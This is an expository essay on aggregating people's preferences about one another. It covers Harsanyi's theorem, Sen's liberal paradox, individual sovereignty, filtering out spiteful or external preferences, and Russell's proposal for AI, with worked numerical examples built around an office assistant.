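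In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (Milgrom, 1993), the economist Paul Milgrom argued against counting people's concern for others in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask what people would pay for a public good such as cleaner air. If their answers include what they would pay for the sake of others, adding up the answers counts the others' benefit twice. Milgrom therefore wanted to add up only private valuations, or what people would pay for their own benefit.

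*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) uses an example to show how the mistake can hurt the people whose feelings are included. Alice and Bob live together and can rent a larger flat, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra 250 dollars a month. Each would pay 100 dollars for their own room and, out of affection, 50 dollars for the other to have theirs. The total is 300 dollars, which is more than the extra rent. But if they take the flat and split the extra rent, both are worse off, because each pays 125 dollars for a room worth 100 to them and also regrets that the other has made a bad deal.

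The calculation counted Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but left out her displeasure at his rent. If we include both, each loses 25 dollars privately and minds the other's loss at half strength, for a total loss of 37.50 each, so the flat now also fails when we add full utilities. Whenever everyone receives the same total concern from others, counting that concern multiplies all gains and losses by the same factor and changes no decision. Counting concern makes a difference in the technician case because Ben has friends and Cara doesn't. Mori raises the same worry about people with many friends or a large family.

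According to Bergstrom's summary, the economist Michael Hanemann replied to Milgrom that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other. The people who care about Ben lose something when he goes without help. If Ana would give up an hour of her time so that he gets help, it seems odd to record her as indifferent.

Hanemann's reply is persuasive when Ben's troubles make Ana suffer, for instance by keeping her awake. But then her sleep is part of her own benefit, so Milgrom's method would count it too. The reply is less persuasive if Ana simply prefers that Ben do well and would be no worse off if he didn't. Cara can accept that this preference is sincere and still ask why she should lose the technician because of it. The reply shows that the preference belongs to a real person with a stake in the decision, but not how much it should count against someone who has no one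 to speak for her.

In this example, the assistant could keep full utilities and use the weights to correct for Ben's popularity, but this would fail if he had more friends. If everyone else has a weight of 1, his three friends already contribute 0.9 for each unit of his benefit, so a weight of 0.1 on his own utility brings the total to 1. If a fourth colleague became equally fond of him, the friends would contribute 1.2, and Ben's own weight would have to be −0.2. The theorem doesn't allow this, because all weights are positive under the strict Pareto principle.

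The negative weight is a sign that the two aims conflict. Suppose a plan gives Ben 10 more units of benefit and takes 2.9 from each of his four friends. Each friend gains 3 through concern for Ben, which outweighs the loss, so all five want the plan. Nobody else is affected, yet the plan lowers total benefit by 1.6. This couldn't happen with only three friends, because none of them would accept a loss of more than 3, so together they would lose at most 9, which is less than Ben's gain.

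Bergstrom proves a more general version of this for people whose concern for others is non-paternalistic. He calls a project potentially Pareto improving if some way of paying for it leaves everyone better off, altruistic feelings included. Every project whose private benefits exceed its cost meets this standard, so Milgrom's method never approves a project that couldn't leave everyone better off. But it can reject projects that could, since people may accept a private loss for the sake of someone they care about.

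### When everyone has views about everyone

Ben's friends almost doubled the weight of his benefit. In a society of millions, each person's fortunes mildly concern a great many others, who may also have views about how society should distribute income. *The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio, 2025) shows that if a society's ranking of options satisfies the Pareto principle, it must closely mirror its members' ethical views.

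In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility has two parts:

$$U_i = u_i(c_i) + v_i(c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

The first part is the utility person $i$ gets from her own consumption, $c_i$. The second, $v_i$, is her paternalistic assessment of everybody's consumption. The $v_i$ then almost wholly determine any welfare function that rises with each person's utility.

A simple sum of utilities illustrates why this might happen, though it is not their proof. Ana's consumption enters her own $u$ once, but it enters everybody's $v$. Suppose each person's utility from their own income equals that income, so nobody minds taking fair gambles with it. Each person also adds the square root of every other person's income, so they care more about an extra euro for a poor stranger than for a rich one. Now compare a policy that gives two people 50 each with one that gives them 10 and 100, leaving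 everybody else's income the same.

The unequal policy is better by 10 in terms of own income (110 against 100). The square roots add up to about 14.14 under the equal policy and 13.16 under the unequal one, a difference of about 0.98. This difference is counted $n - 1$ times, because $n - 1$ people care about each income. The unequal policy therefore has the slightly higher sum in a group of 11, but the equal policy has the higher sum in a group of 12. In a group of 1,000, the concern for equality favors the equal policy by about 979, while own income favors the unequal one by 10.

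When people are self-regarding, Harsanyi's theorem ties the group's attitude to inequality to the members' attitude to risks in their own lives. Here the members are neutral about those risks, yet the large group still dislikes inequality about as strongly as its members dislike it among strangers. Eden and Piacquadio find that aversion to inequality among strangers tightly limits how much inequality a welfare function can allow. Similarly, they conclude that if people are paternalistic about one another's choices, the welfare function must be paternalistic too. Suppose that having the old armchair rather than the ergonomic chair is worth 1 unit to Ben, and that his having the ergonomic chair instead is worth 0.1 to each of his colleagues. With eleven colleagues, their preferences add up to 1.1, so maximizing the sum of utilities means giving Ben the ergonomic chair.

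The result in the illustration depends heavily on whether concern for each stranger shrinks as the group grows. If people add the *average* square root of other people's incomes instead of the total, their concern for equality is worth 0.98 in total, however many people there are. The unequal policy then always has the higher sum. A survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest, which Bergstrom discusses, suggests that concern for each stranger does shrink. People in Greensboro, North Carolina, were willing to pay about five times as much to reduce a certain hazard for the whole state as for themselves alone, but only about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country.

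Even so, if everyone in the state answered like that, the private value of a person's safety would make up only a fifth of the total, and other people's concern would make up the rest. The payments were hypothetical, and Bergstrom allows that people may have overstated their altruism. But self-regarding preferences would make up most of the total only if the overstatement were large.

Whether this is welcome depends on what one thinks of those views. If the Pareto principle is sound, what people think about justice is good evidence of what a society should do, which is how Eden and Piacquadio present their result. But the mathematics works the same way if people mostly agree that some group deserves less.

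### The Pareto principle or the utilities?

Someone who dislikes these consequences can question either the Pareto principle as applied to full preferences or the utilities that go into the sum. Critics also dispute the expected-utility conditions, but those conditions are not the reason Ben's friends have a say over the technician.

The Pareto principle can have strange results when it is applied to full preferences. The usual defence of the principle is that nobody can complain if the group chooses an option everyone prefers. Suppose, though, that each of the eleven people in an office slightly resents the others' benefits, with a coefficient of −0.15 for each of ten colleagues. If a plan gives each person a benefit of 8, everyone's full utility is $8 - 10 \times 0.15 \times 8 = -4$. If another plan gives each person 6, everyone's full utility is −3. All eleven prefer the plan that gives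 them less, so the Pareto principle requires it.

If we give up the principle, the theorem no longer provides a reason to add anything. We can keep the argument by changing the utilities instead. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in stating the theorem in terms of what is good *for* each person, whereas Harsanyi stated it in terms of what each person prefers. Ana's wish that Ben do well then enters the sum only to the extent that his doing well is good for her. If we go further and use own benefits alone, the Pareto principle becomes the claim that a plan is better if it is better for everyone's own benefit. The proof still works, and the group maximises a weighted sum of own benefits. In the office of eleven, each person then gets 8.

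This looks like the better place to object, but it also has a drawback. When Ben's four friends wanted to give up 2.9 each so that he could have 10, a rule that maximises total benefit would block the transfer, even though everyone involved wanted it. The rule could still allow the friends to give Ben things themselves, if those things can be given away. But overruling the office of eleven can't be justified by saying that some member objected, since none did. The justification has to be that what people get matters more than what they want for one another, and that applies to the generous friends as much as to the resentful colleagues. To grant the friends' wish and refuse the office's, an assistant has to judge preferences by their content, as Harsanyi did when he proposed leaving antisocial ones out of the sum.

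## Can unanimous wishes and control over one's own affairs both be respected?

Overruling a unanimous group takes a strong reason. One possible reason is that people should control their own affairs. Ben, for example, should decide whether he sits in an armchair, whatever his colleagues think about his back. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even a very weak version of this idea can conflict with the Pareto principle. The paper starts from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal, but the conflict with the Pareto principle is more surprising because that principle applies only when everyone agrees.

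### Two readers and one book

Sen's example has two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy Prude's reading it even more. The Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes an account in which Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy his own corruption.

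| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If the choice is between Prude reading and nobody reading, only Prude's reading is at stake. He would rather not read, so the group should rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". If the choice is between Lewd reading and nobody reading, only Lewd's reading is at stake. He would rather read, so the group should rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". If the choice is between Prude reading and Lewd reading, both men prefer that Prude read, so by the Pareto principle the group should rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

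The ranking now goes in a circle. Lewd reading beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading, which beats Lewd reading. Whichever option the group picks, another one ranks above it.

The example illustrates a general theorem. If a rule follows the Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, some combination of preferences will produce such a cycle. The pairs don't have to overlap. Suppose Ana decides between $p$ and $q$, and Ben between $r$ and $s$. If Ana's ranking is $s, p, q, r$ and Ben's is $q, r, s, p$, then $p$ beats $q$ because of Ana, $q$ beats $r$ unanimously, $r$ beats $s$ because of Ben, and $s$ beats $p$ unanimously.

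Some made-up numbers illustrate how much meddling this takes. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of utility if he reads the book himself and 2 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if Prude reads it.

| | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lewd reads | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unanimous wish exists only because each man cares more about the other's reading than about his own. If Lewd's reading lowered Prude's utility by only 0.5, Prude would rather let Lewd have the book, and the cycle would disappear even if Lewd's preferences stayed the same. With the numbers in the table, the sum of full utilities is highest when Prude reads the book, which he dislikes but which both men prefer to Lewd reading it. If reading the book lowered Prude's utility by 5 and Lewd's reading it lowered Prude's utility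 by 6, the cycle would remain, but the sum would be highest when nobody reads it.

Allan Gibbard's 1974 variant doesn't need a unanimous wish. It gives each person the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that person's own affairs. Suppose Ana and Ben each wear a white or a blue shirt, and Ana wants to match Ben while Ben wants to differ from her. If both wear white, Ben should be free to change to blue. Ana should then be free to change to blue as well, after which Ben changes back to white, and then so does Ana. Each person prefers the result of each change they make, but after four changes both are wearing white again.

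### Ways out

The theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of preferences, so one response is to exclude some combinations. Mori lists several papers that do this for outcomes with a separate part for each person. In the book example, it would be enough to assume that at least one of the men cares more about his own reading than about the other's. But an assistant can't choose its principals' preferences, so it still needs a rule for the excluded combinations, even if they rarely occur.

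Another response is to let people trade their rights. In the account that Crooked Timber quotes, Prude and Lewd agree that Prude alone will read the book. Prude would most prefer that nobody read it, and the Pareto principle only ranks his reading it above Lewd's reading it. The account therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls the deal their joint first preference and says that the principle requires it for that reason. Prude still has a good reason to accept. He can't have his first preference as long as Lewd is free to read the book, and Lewd will abstain only if Prude reads it.

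Gibbard proposed that a person's right lapses if insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous wishes, to something they like less than the option they used it to reject. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself. Prude's right therefore lapses, and he reads the book.

Prude would like to break the deal. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather put it in a drawer, so someone has to make sure that he reads it. Forcing him seems defensible if he really signed the agreement, but much harder to defend if an assistant merely inferred from both men's preferences that they would have signed. An assistant that treats this inference as consent will set the right aside whenever it conflicts with a unanimous wish of this kind, so the right no longer protects anyone from the Pareto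 principle.

### Individual sovereignty

Mori gives up the Pareto principle instead, noting that many writers find it less compelling when people have preferences about one another. The model divides each outcome into parts, such as Ana's desk and hours ($x_A$) and Ben's desk and hours ($x_B$), and assumes that each person's utility is a sum of two terms:

$$U_A = u_A(x_A) + v_A(x_B)$$

The first term is Ana's self-regarding utility, which in the running example is her own benefit. The second is everything she feels about what Ben gets, which can include affection, spite or firm views about his chair. This form is called *additive separability*, and it means that Ben's part never changes how much Ana's own part is worth to her.

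*Individual sovereignty* requires the group to defer to a person when only that person's outcome is at stake. More precisely, if two gambles give everyone else the same chances of the same results and differ only in what may happen to Ana, the group must rank them as Ana does. This is much stronger than the condition in the book example, where each man controlled a single pair of options. It also covers attitudes to risk. In Mori's example, a seatbelt law violates sovereignty because it imposes more caution than the passenger wants, even though the passenger and society agree that injury is bad.

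This requirement makes option Y (7 for Ana, 10 for Ben) better than option X (6 for each), however much Ana resents Ben's 10. The move from X to Y can be split into two steps. The first raises Ana's part from 6 to 7 and leaves Ben's at 6. Only Ana's part changes and she likes the change, so the group must approve. The second raises Ben's part from 6 to 10. Ana resents this step but has no say over it, because only Ben's part changes. He likes the change, so the group must approve again.

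Mori's first theorem generalises this. If preferences are separable and the group maximises expected utility, then individual sovereignty holds exactly when the group's utility is

$$S = k_A\,u_A(x_A) + k_B\,u_B(x_B)$$

with positive weights. (Harsanyi's theorem gives a similar sum, but of full utilities, because it starts from the Pareto principle.)

Such a sum satisfies sovereignty. If only Ana's part changes, Ben's term stays the same, and the group's utility changes by $k_A$ times the change in Ana's self-regarding utility. Because $k_A$ is positive, the group and Ana rank the options the same way.

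The proof in the other direction starts from the same kind of comparison as the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, between a gamble in which Ana and Ben win or lose together and one in which only one of them wins. Each person has the same chance of winning in both gambles, so with separable preferences Ana is indifferent. By sovereignty, the group must be indifferent too, so its utility is also a sum of a term for Ana and a term for the rest. The same is true for every other person. Changing one person's part at a time, as in the move from X to Y, shows that the group's utility is a sum of one term per person. Finally, the group must rank all gambles over Ana's part as Ana does. Two expected-utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the group's term for Ana is her self-regarding utility multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that doesn't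 affect the ranking.

Y scores higher than X in every such sum, by $k_A + 4k_B$. In the book example, the sum is highest if Lewd reads the book. It rises by Lewd's weight if he reads it, stays the same if nobody does, and falls by Prude's weight if Prude does.

Mori contrasts the theorem with Eden and Piacquadio's. In their model, a society's ranking largely ignores what people want for themselves if the society follows the Pareto principle, and what they want for one another if it follows sovereignty.

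### The price

Now suppose that Ana and Ben both have an $e$ of 2, so each loses two units of utility for every unit of benefit the other gets.

| Benefits (Ana, Ben) | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 7, 6 | −5 | −8 |
| 6, 7 | −8 | −5 |
| 7, 7 | −7 | −7 |

Both prefer 6 and 6 to 7 and 7. A weighted sum of their own benefits favours 7 and 7 whatever the weights, so following that rule goes against what both of them want. The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If the assistant asks each of them separately whether they want a seventh unit, each says yes, and both dislike the result. They could agree to do without it, but each would then want to break the agreement, just as Prude would.

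Such a pair would be unusual. With an $e$ of 2, a responder in the ultimatum game would reject any offer below two thirds of the money. If Ana and Ben minded only being behind, they would both choose 7 and 7, where neither is behind. But small feelings can add up in a large group, as they did in the office of eleven, and respecting sovereignty would mean overruling that office too.

Many people will find it easy to overrule spite. The same rule can overrule generosity, though, and whether it does depends on the weights.

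### Where the weights come from

The first theorem requires only that the weights be positive. That is little help when the assistant has one parking space for two people who both want it, because the choice depends on whose benefit counts for more. Mori's second theorem derives the weights from people's concern for one another.

The geometric-mean rule assumes that each person already ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's self-regarding utility. Suppose Ana counts a unit of her own benefit four times as much as a unit of Ben's, while Ben counts the two equally. The group takes the *geometric mean* of their ratios, 4 and 1, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Since $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$, the group counts Ana's benefit twice as much as Ben's.

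With only two people, the theorem's conditions would also allow an ordinary average, which gives 2.5:1. The case for the geometric mean needs a third person. Suppose the three members of an office assign these weights to one another's benefits:

| Whose view | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Cara's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cara's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we take the arithmetic mean of the ratios, Ana counts 2 times as much as Ben, and Ben counts 0.75 times as much as Cara. Ana should then count 1.5 times as much as Cara, but the mean ratio of Ana's weight to Cara's is 1.75. Geometric means avoid this inconsistency. They make Ana's weight 1.59 times Ben's and Ben's 0.63 times Cara's, so Ana and Cara count equally, and comparing the two directly gives the same result.

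Mori proves that for three or more people the geometric mean is the only method that satisfies three conditions. First, if everyone has the same preferences, the group must adopt them. Second, it must not matter who holds which preferences. Third, when a decision affects only some people, preferences about the others must have no influence. Rescaling everyone's full utility to run from 0 to 1 fails the third condition because, in a decision that affects only Ana and Ben, a person's influence would depend on how much they care about Cara.

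Because the rule ignores who holds which preferences, Ana's own view of how much she should count is one among many. She still controls what counts as good for her, but in a group of 1,000 the weight it gets depends almost entirely on what the other 999 think of her. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices about race, gender or class. If the rule is meant to describe how politics already works, Mori sees this as a reason to have courts and constitutions that respond less directly to preferences.

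Geometric means are also sensitive to very small weights. If nine of ten colleagues count Ben and Cara equally and one counts Cara's benefit at a millionth of Ben's, the group counts Ben's benefit about four times as much as Cara's. If that one colleague gave Cara zero weight, the group would too, and she would lose her sovereignty. The theorem avoids this by assuming that everyone gives everyone a positive weight, which Mori calls a strong assumption. It rules out envy, spite and indifference, so the method can't produce weights for the original Ana, whose coefficient for Ben is negative. A person's concern for someone else must also follow that other person's own tastes and attitude to risk, which rules out wanting the ergonomic chair for Ben when he prefers the armchair.

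Even within these limits, the rule can reject something that everyone wants. Mori gives an example with three people, to which we add a plan. Ana counts all three benefits equally. Ben and Cara each count Ana's benefit as much as their own, but each other's at only an eighth. The group's weights are then 1 for Ana and ½ each for Ben and Cara. Suppose Ana offers to give up 11 units so that Ben and Cara gain 10 each. The plan is worth $-11 + 10 + 10 = 9$ to Ana and $-11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25$ to Ben, and the same to Cara as to Ben. All three favour it, but the group's sum is $-11 + 5 + 5 = -1$, so the rule rejects it. This is a more serious objection than the case of mutual spite, because nobody here is envious, spiteful or meddling.

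### What separability leaves out

Separability requires an extra unit of benefit to be worth the same to Ana however much Ben has. Steady spite and steady altruism satisfy this, but a dislike of being behind does not. If Ana loses half a unit for every unit by which Ben is ahead, an extra unit is worth 1.5 to her when she is behind and 1 when she is ahead. Mori points out that additive utility functions are common in research on preferences about others, but the two gap-based models that Sobel reviews, Fehr and Schmidt's and Bolton and Ockenfels's, aren't additive.

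Ana may still care about the gap between Ben and Cara, because her second term can include it. But she can't care about equality between herself and others, which is an odd restriction on people who are supposed to care about fairness.

Without separability, sovereignty can lead to a contradiction. If Ana minds being behind, she prefers a coin toss that gives her and Ben either 6 each or nothing to one that gives 6 to only one of them. If Ben cares only about his own benefit, he is indifferent between the two tosses. Ben's chances are the same in both, so the group must share Ana's preference. But Ana's chances are also the same in both, so the group must also be indifferent, as Ben is.

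Gibbard's shirt example has the same problem without any gambling. Ana's best colour depends on Ben's, so her preferences aren't separable, and giving each of them control over their own shirt produces a cycle. Preferences that depend on peers are a milder and more common case. If a pupil ranks schools by who else will be there, her ranking changes with where the other pupils go, so there may be no definite preference for the group to defer to.

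Disagreement about probabilities causes a related difficulty. In an example of Mori's, two people prefer different plans, and the results of both plans depend on uncertain events. Each believes that their preferred plan raises their own chance of a good result from a quarter to three quarters and leaves the other person's chance at one half. Each therefore thinks that only their own outcome is at stake. Mori restricts sovereignty to gambles whose odds everyone agrees on, and then recovers a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities.

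### When one person's gain moves someone else

Sovereignty applies only to pairs of options that differ in just one person's part, and when resources are limited there may be no such pair. Suppose Ana and two other people must share three desks, one each. Ana can't move to another desk unless its occupant moves too, so every change affects at least two people. Mori shows that sovereignty then places no restriction on the group.

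It also becomes impossible to tell what Ana wants for herself. Suppose her full utility is 2 when she has desk $a$, 1 when she has $b$ and 0 when she has $c$. She may simply like $a$ best, or she may like $c$ best but mind even more when the other two have $a$ and $b$. Since the others' desks determine hers, no choice among these allocations could reveal which is true.

With a fourth desk, one person at a time can move to the vacant desk, and a series of such moves leads from any allocation to any other. Mori proves that when single-person changes link all the options in this way, the first theorem holds again. It also holds if someone may be left without a desk. The same reasoning applies to school places if there is at least one spare seat, and to a budget if the assistant may leave part of it unspent. It doesn't apply to choosing partners for joint projects, because assigning Ana to Ben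 always changes the outcome for both.

Whether sovereignty protects people can therefore depend on which plans are on the list. If X and Y are the only plans available, the assistant could choose X without violating sovereignty, because the two plans differ in both Ana's part and Ben's. The argument for Y needed an intermediate plan that gives Ana 7 and leaves Ben at 6. Once that plan is on the list, a group that respects sovereignty must prefer Y to X, even if nobody would ever choose the intermediate plan.

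## Should envious, spiteful and meddling preferences count?

Individual sovereignty stops Ana from blocking Ben's gain, whatever her reason for minding it. Another way to protect Ben is to decide whether Ana's preference should count in the sum at all. Some writers who take this approach exclude only hostile preferences, while others exclude everything a person wants for anyone else.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts an example from Bernard Williams that shows why some theorists want to exclude certain preferences from the sum of utilities. A majority dislikes a small minority so much that merely knowing of its presence is unpleasant. If expelling the minority would lower each member's utility by 100 units and raise each prejudiced person's by 0.5, expulsion would increase total utility whenever there were more than 200 prejudiced people for every victim. Most people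 would say that the majority's relief is no reason for expulsion, however many people feel it.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every preference. Chang reports that Hare conceded that a sufficiently intense desire to be rid of a group would outweigh its members' suffering, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazis had desires that strong. Chang answers that the desires needn't be strong if enough people have them. In the office of eleven, for example, ten colleagues with a coefficient of only −0.15 were enough to make Ben's weight negative.

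Hare's second defence, in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, is that people who work out what is best case by case make too many mistakes, so a utilitarian should teach them simple principles that usually give good results. A developer could give an assistant the rule "ignore spite" for the same reason. Spite would still count in principle, and the rule would be only as good as the developer's estimate of its results.

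### Removing ill will

John Harsanyi wanted to exclude such preferences in principle. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defends *preference autonomy*, the view that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. However, he makes two changes before adding preferences up. First, he replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their *true* preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. If Ana objects to Ben's hours only because she misread the rota, this step removes her objection. Second, he excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences.

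His premise is that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Ana gives the assistant a reason to help her, but not to help her hurt Ben out of malice. She remains a member of the moral community, so the assistant still counts her own benefit in full and ignores only her hostile preferences. In the running example, it sets $e$ to zero and chooses Y.

Kind preferences still count, because wanting Ben to do well expresses the goodwill on which the theory rests. His three friends' preferences about the technician therefore count. Well-meant meddling preferences seem to count too. Ben's colleagues bear him no ill will when they want him to have the ergonomic chair, and enough of them can outweigh his preference for the armchair. Preference autonomy doesn't prevent this, because it makes Ben's wants the test of what is good for him, while his colleagues'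 wishes count as part of their own utilities.

Harsanyi didn't claim to have a general test for which preferences to exclude. In a footnote he regrets that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we must respect only legitimate interests, offered no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi's own argument is also incomplete. It implies that we needn't help Ana hurt Ben, but Ben still gets 6 under X, and it isn't obvious that withholding four more units counts as hurting him.

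### Removing everything a person wants for others

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin calls a preference *personal* if it is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and *external* if it is about whether someone else should have it. Adding up preferences looks fair because everyone counts equally, but Dworkin argues that people no longer count as equals once the sum includes external preferences, because what each person gets then depends partly on how much others like or respect them.

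That argument applies to affection as well as contempt. Dworkin imagines people who don't swim but want the town to build a pool because they admire athletes. Their support puts swimmers ahead of people who would rather have a theatre, although the non-swimmers would get nothing from the pool. On this view the assistant should ignore Ana's spite, the affection of Ben's friends and his colleagues' opinions about his chair. Cara then gets the technician, because she would benefit more.

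Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences can be hard to separate. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own surroundings, but he has it because of what he thinks of black people. A vote can't separate the two, so in practice Dworkin wanted rights to protect people from decisions that others' external preferences were likely to determine, rather than relying on a filter to remove those preferences.

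In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin defends filtering out some preferences because they are so perverse that they forfeit any claim to our respect. He argues that if we look only at utilities, we can't tell whether a starving person's utility comes from eating or from indulging his sadism. This is a reason to exclude sadistic preferences and keep kind ones, but everyday envy may not be perverse enough to exclude.

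Amartya Sen had made a similar comparison. In one case, a government takes wealth from a rich person to help a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the rich one for pleasure. If everyone's utility is the same in both cases, a rule based only on utilities must rank the two cases equally. Sen concluded that we need information other than utility. According to Chang, Goodin objected that the reasons people want things are still information about their utilities.

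Even if Goodin is right about the label, someone has to decide which reasons disqualify a preference. Iason Gabriel makes a related point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He writes that designers' approach is no longer strictly empirical once they apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, replying to Harsanyi, proposed asking whether another person's welfare affects one's own, regardless of whether the preference is kind or hostile. Under this test, as under Milgrom's method, sleep that Ana loses over Ben's hours would count, but a detached objection to them wouldn't, and neither would a friend's detached wish that Ben do well.

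### What a filter may throw away

Harsanyi lists envy and resentment together, but John Rawls distinguished them in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). An envious person is hostile to someone else's greater good even though it takes nothing from her, and she would give up something of her own to see him lose it. A resentful person believes that the other's advantage comes from injustice or wrongdoing, and she must be ready to say what the wrong was. Suppose Ben gets better shifts under Y because he took credit for Cara's work. Ana then has a complaint, which an assistant would also remove if it deleted her resentment.

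Rawls also thought that envy could be *excusable*, when a person has so much less than others that it wounds her self-respect and we can't reasonably expect her not to feel bitter. He used this envy to test his principles of justice rather than adding it to a sum of utilities. He derived the principles for people assumed to be free of envy, and then asked whether following them would produce enough excusable envy to make a society unstable. Ana's envy would be a reason to examine how the office distributes hours, but it wouldn't be weighed against Ben's benefit.

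Envy may also win people a fairer share. In an early draft, *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, Tyssedal (2024) models two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each cares first about their position relative to the other and second about how much they get. Suppose a stag is worth 20, and each could catch a hare worth 4 alone. A weaker hunter who cares only about food would accept 5 from a stronger partner. If she refuses to take less than her partner, she holds out for 10 and gets it, because the stronger hunter needs her help.

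Ana's envy can give her similar leverage. Suppose the assistant can transfer one unit of benefit from Ben to Ana, so that Y gives her 8 and him 9. With an $e$ of 0.5, her utility is then 3.5, compared with 3 under X, and both of them prefer the amended plan to X. An assistant that ignored her envy would have no reason to offer her the extra unit.

This is a weak argument for counting envy, because the leverage goes to whoever is most envious rather than to whoever has been wronged. If Ana cared only about herself, she would already accept Y and end up with 7. The hunters' equal split isn't always fair either, since the stronger one may have done most of the work. Tyssedal also finds that concern for relative position can undermine cooperation. Each hunter would most like to catch a hare while the other waits in vain for the stag, because a result of 4 against 0 puts one of them ahead. (He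 acknowledges that always putting relative position first is a strong assumption.)

Another objection is that ignoring Ana's preference doesn't stop her distress. Her distress counts under Ng's test, but the prejudiced majority in Williams's example is distressed too. If such distress counts, a majority that is distressed enough can get its way. If it doesn't, the assistant has to treat a sleepless night as a harm when traffic causes it but not when Ben's hours do.

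The assistant can often avoid this dilemma by treating distress as something to relieve. If Y causes Ana distress worth 2 units, the total is still 15, compared with 12 under X. The assistant can choose Y and look for an easy remedy, such as no longer displaying everyone's hours on a shared screen. That won't help if she would be comforted only by Ben having less.

Dropping kind preferences creates a different problem, because what people want for others is often what they care about most. The loss is small if those others are also principals. Ben's benefit still counts once, as his own, even if the assistant ignores his friends' support for him. But Ana's daughter isn't a principal, so her welfare counts only if Ana's preferences about it do. If the office has 500 euros to give to charity, every preference about who should receive it is external, and a strict version of Dworkin's filter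 leaves the assistant with no preferences on which to base the decision.

Ng's test also excludes some wishes that seem to matter. Hare describes a man who wants above all that his children not starve after his death. He will never know whether they do, so the outcome can't affect how he feels. Hare believes that frustrating a desire harms a person even if he is dead or never finds out. Ng's view counts the children's hunger for their own sake but gives no weight to their father's wish.

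### Russell's proposal for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought Harsanyi's exclusion into AI. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), he lists nastiness among the complications that real people pose for machines meant to satisfy human preferences. He says to "zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)", where *negative altruism* is his term for a negative caring coefficient.

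Russell explains the reasoning in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot serves Alice and Bob by maximising the sum of their utilities, and each of them cares directly about the other's own well-being. Alice's utility is $U_A = w_A + C_{AB} w_B$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are Alice's and Bob's own well-being and $C_{AB}$ is what Russell calls Alice's *caring factor* for Bob. Bob's utility has the same form.

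Russell keeps the positive caring factors. If Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, the robot will typically leave Bob with less well-being than Alice. Russell answers the objection that this is unfair by saying that Bob would be at peace with it and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself.

Russell's claim doesn't follow if the robot maximises the sum of utilities. Suppose it has 10 units of money to divide, and each person's well-being is the square root of what they get. Alice cares only about her own well-being, while Bob cares about hers as much as his own. The sum is highest when Alice gets 8 and Bob gets 2. Bob's utility is then about 4.24, but it would be about 4.47 if they got 5 each, so he would welcome a transfer from Alice. He gets less than he wants because the robot counts Alice's well-being twice, once in her utility and once in his. The claim would be true if Bob had divided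 the money himself.

For negative caring factors, Russell quotes Harsanyi's argument about goodwill and considers it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". He is less sure about pride and envy, which he considers much more common sources of negative altruism than sadism and malice. An endnote gives a formula that he calls somewhat oversimplified:

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B - E_{AB}(w_B - w_A) + P_{AB}(w_A - w_B)$$

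$E_{AB}$ is Alice's envy and $P_{AB}$ her pride. Collecting the terms gives

$$U_A = (1 + E_{AB} + P_{AB})\,w_A + (C_{AB} - E_{AB} - P_{AB})\,w_B$$

Pride and envy therefore reduce the weight on Bob's well-being just as malice would. They also raise the weight on Alice's own.

Russell argues that it is hard to distinguish someone who cares a lot but is envious from someone who cares a little and isn't. Suppose Ana has a caring factor of 0.5 and an envy coefficient of 0.25. Her own benefit then has a weight of 1.25 and Ben's a weight of 0.25, a ratio of five to one. A woman with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy has the same ratio and would make the same choices between plans.

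Removing the envy makes the two women different. In the earlier example, Ana lost a parking space worth 10 to her and 8 to Ben because of her caring coefficient of 0.5. With her envy removed, she loses it again. The woman with a caring coefficient of 0.2 keeps it, because giving it to Ben scores only 9.6. The assistant would have to decide based on a difference it can't detect from the women's choices between plans.

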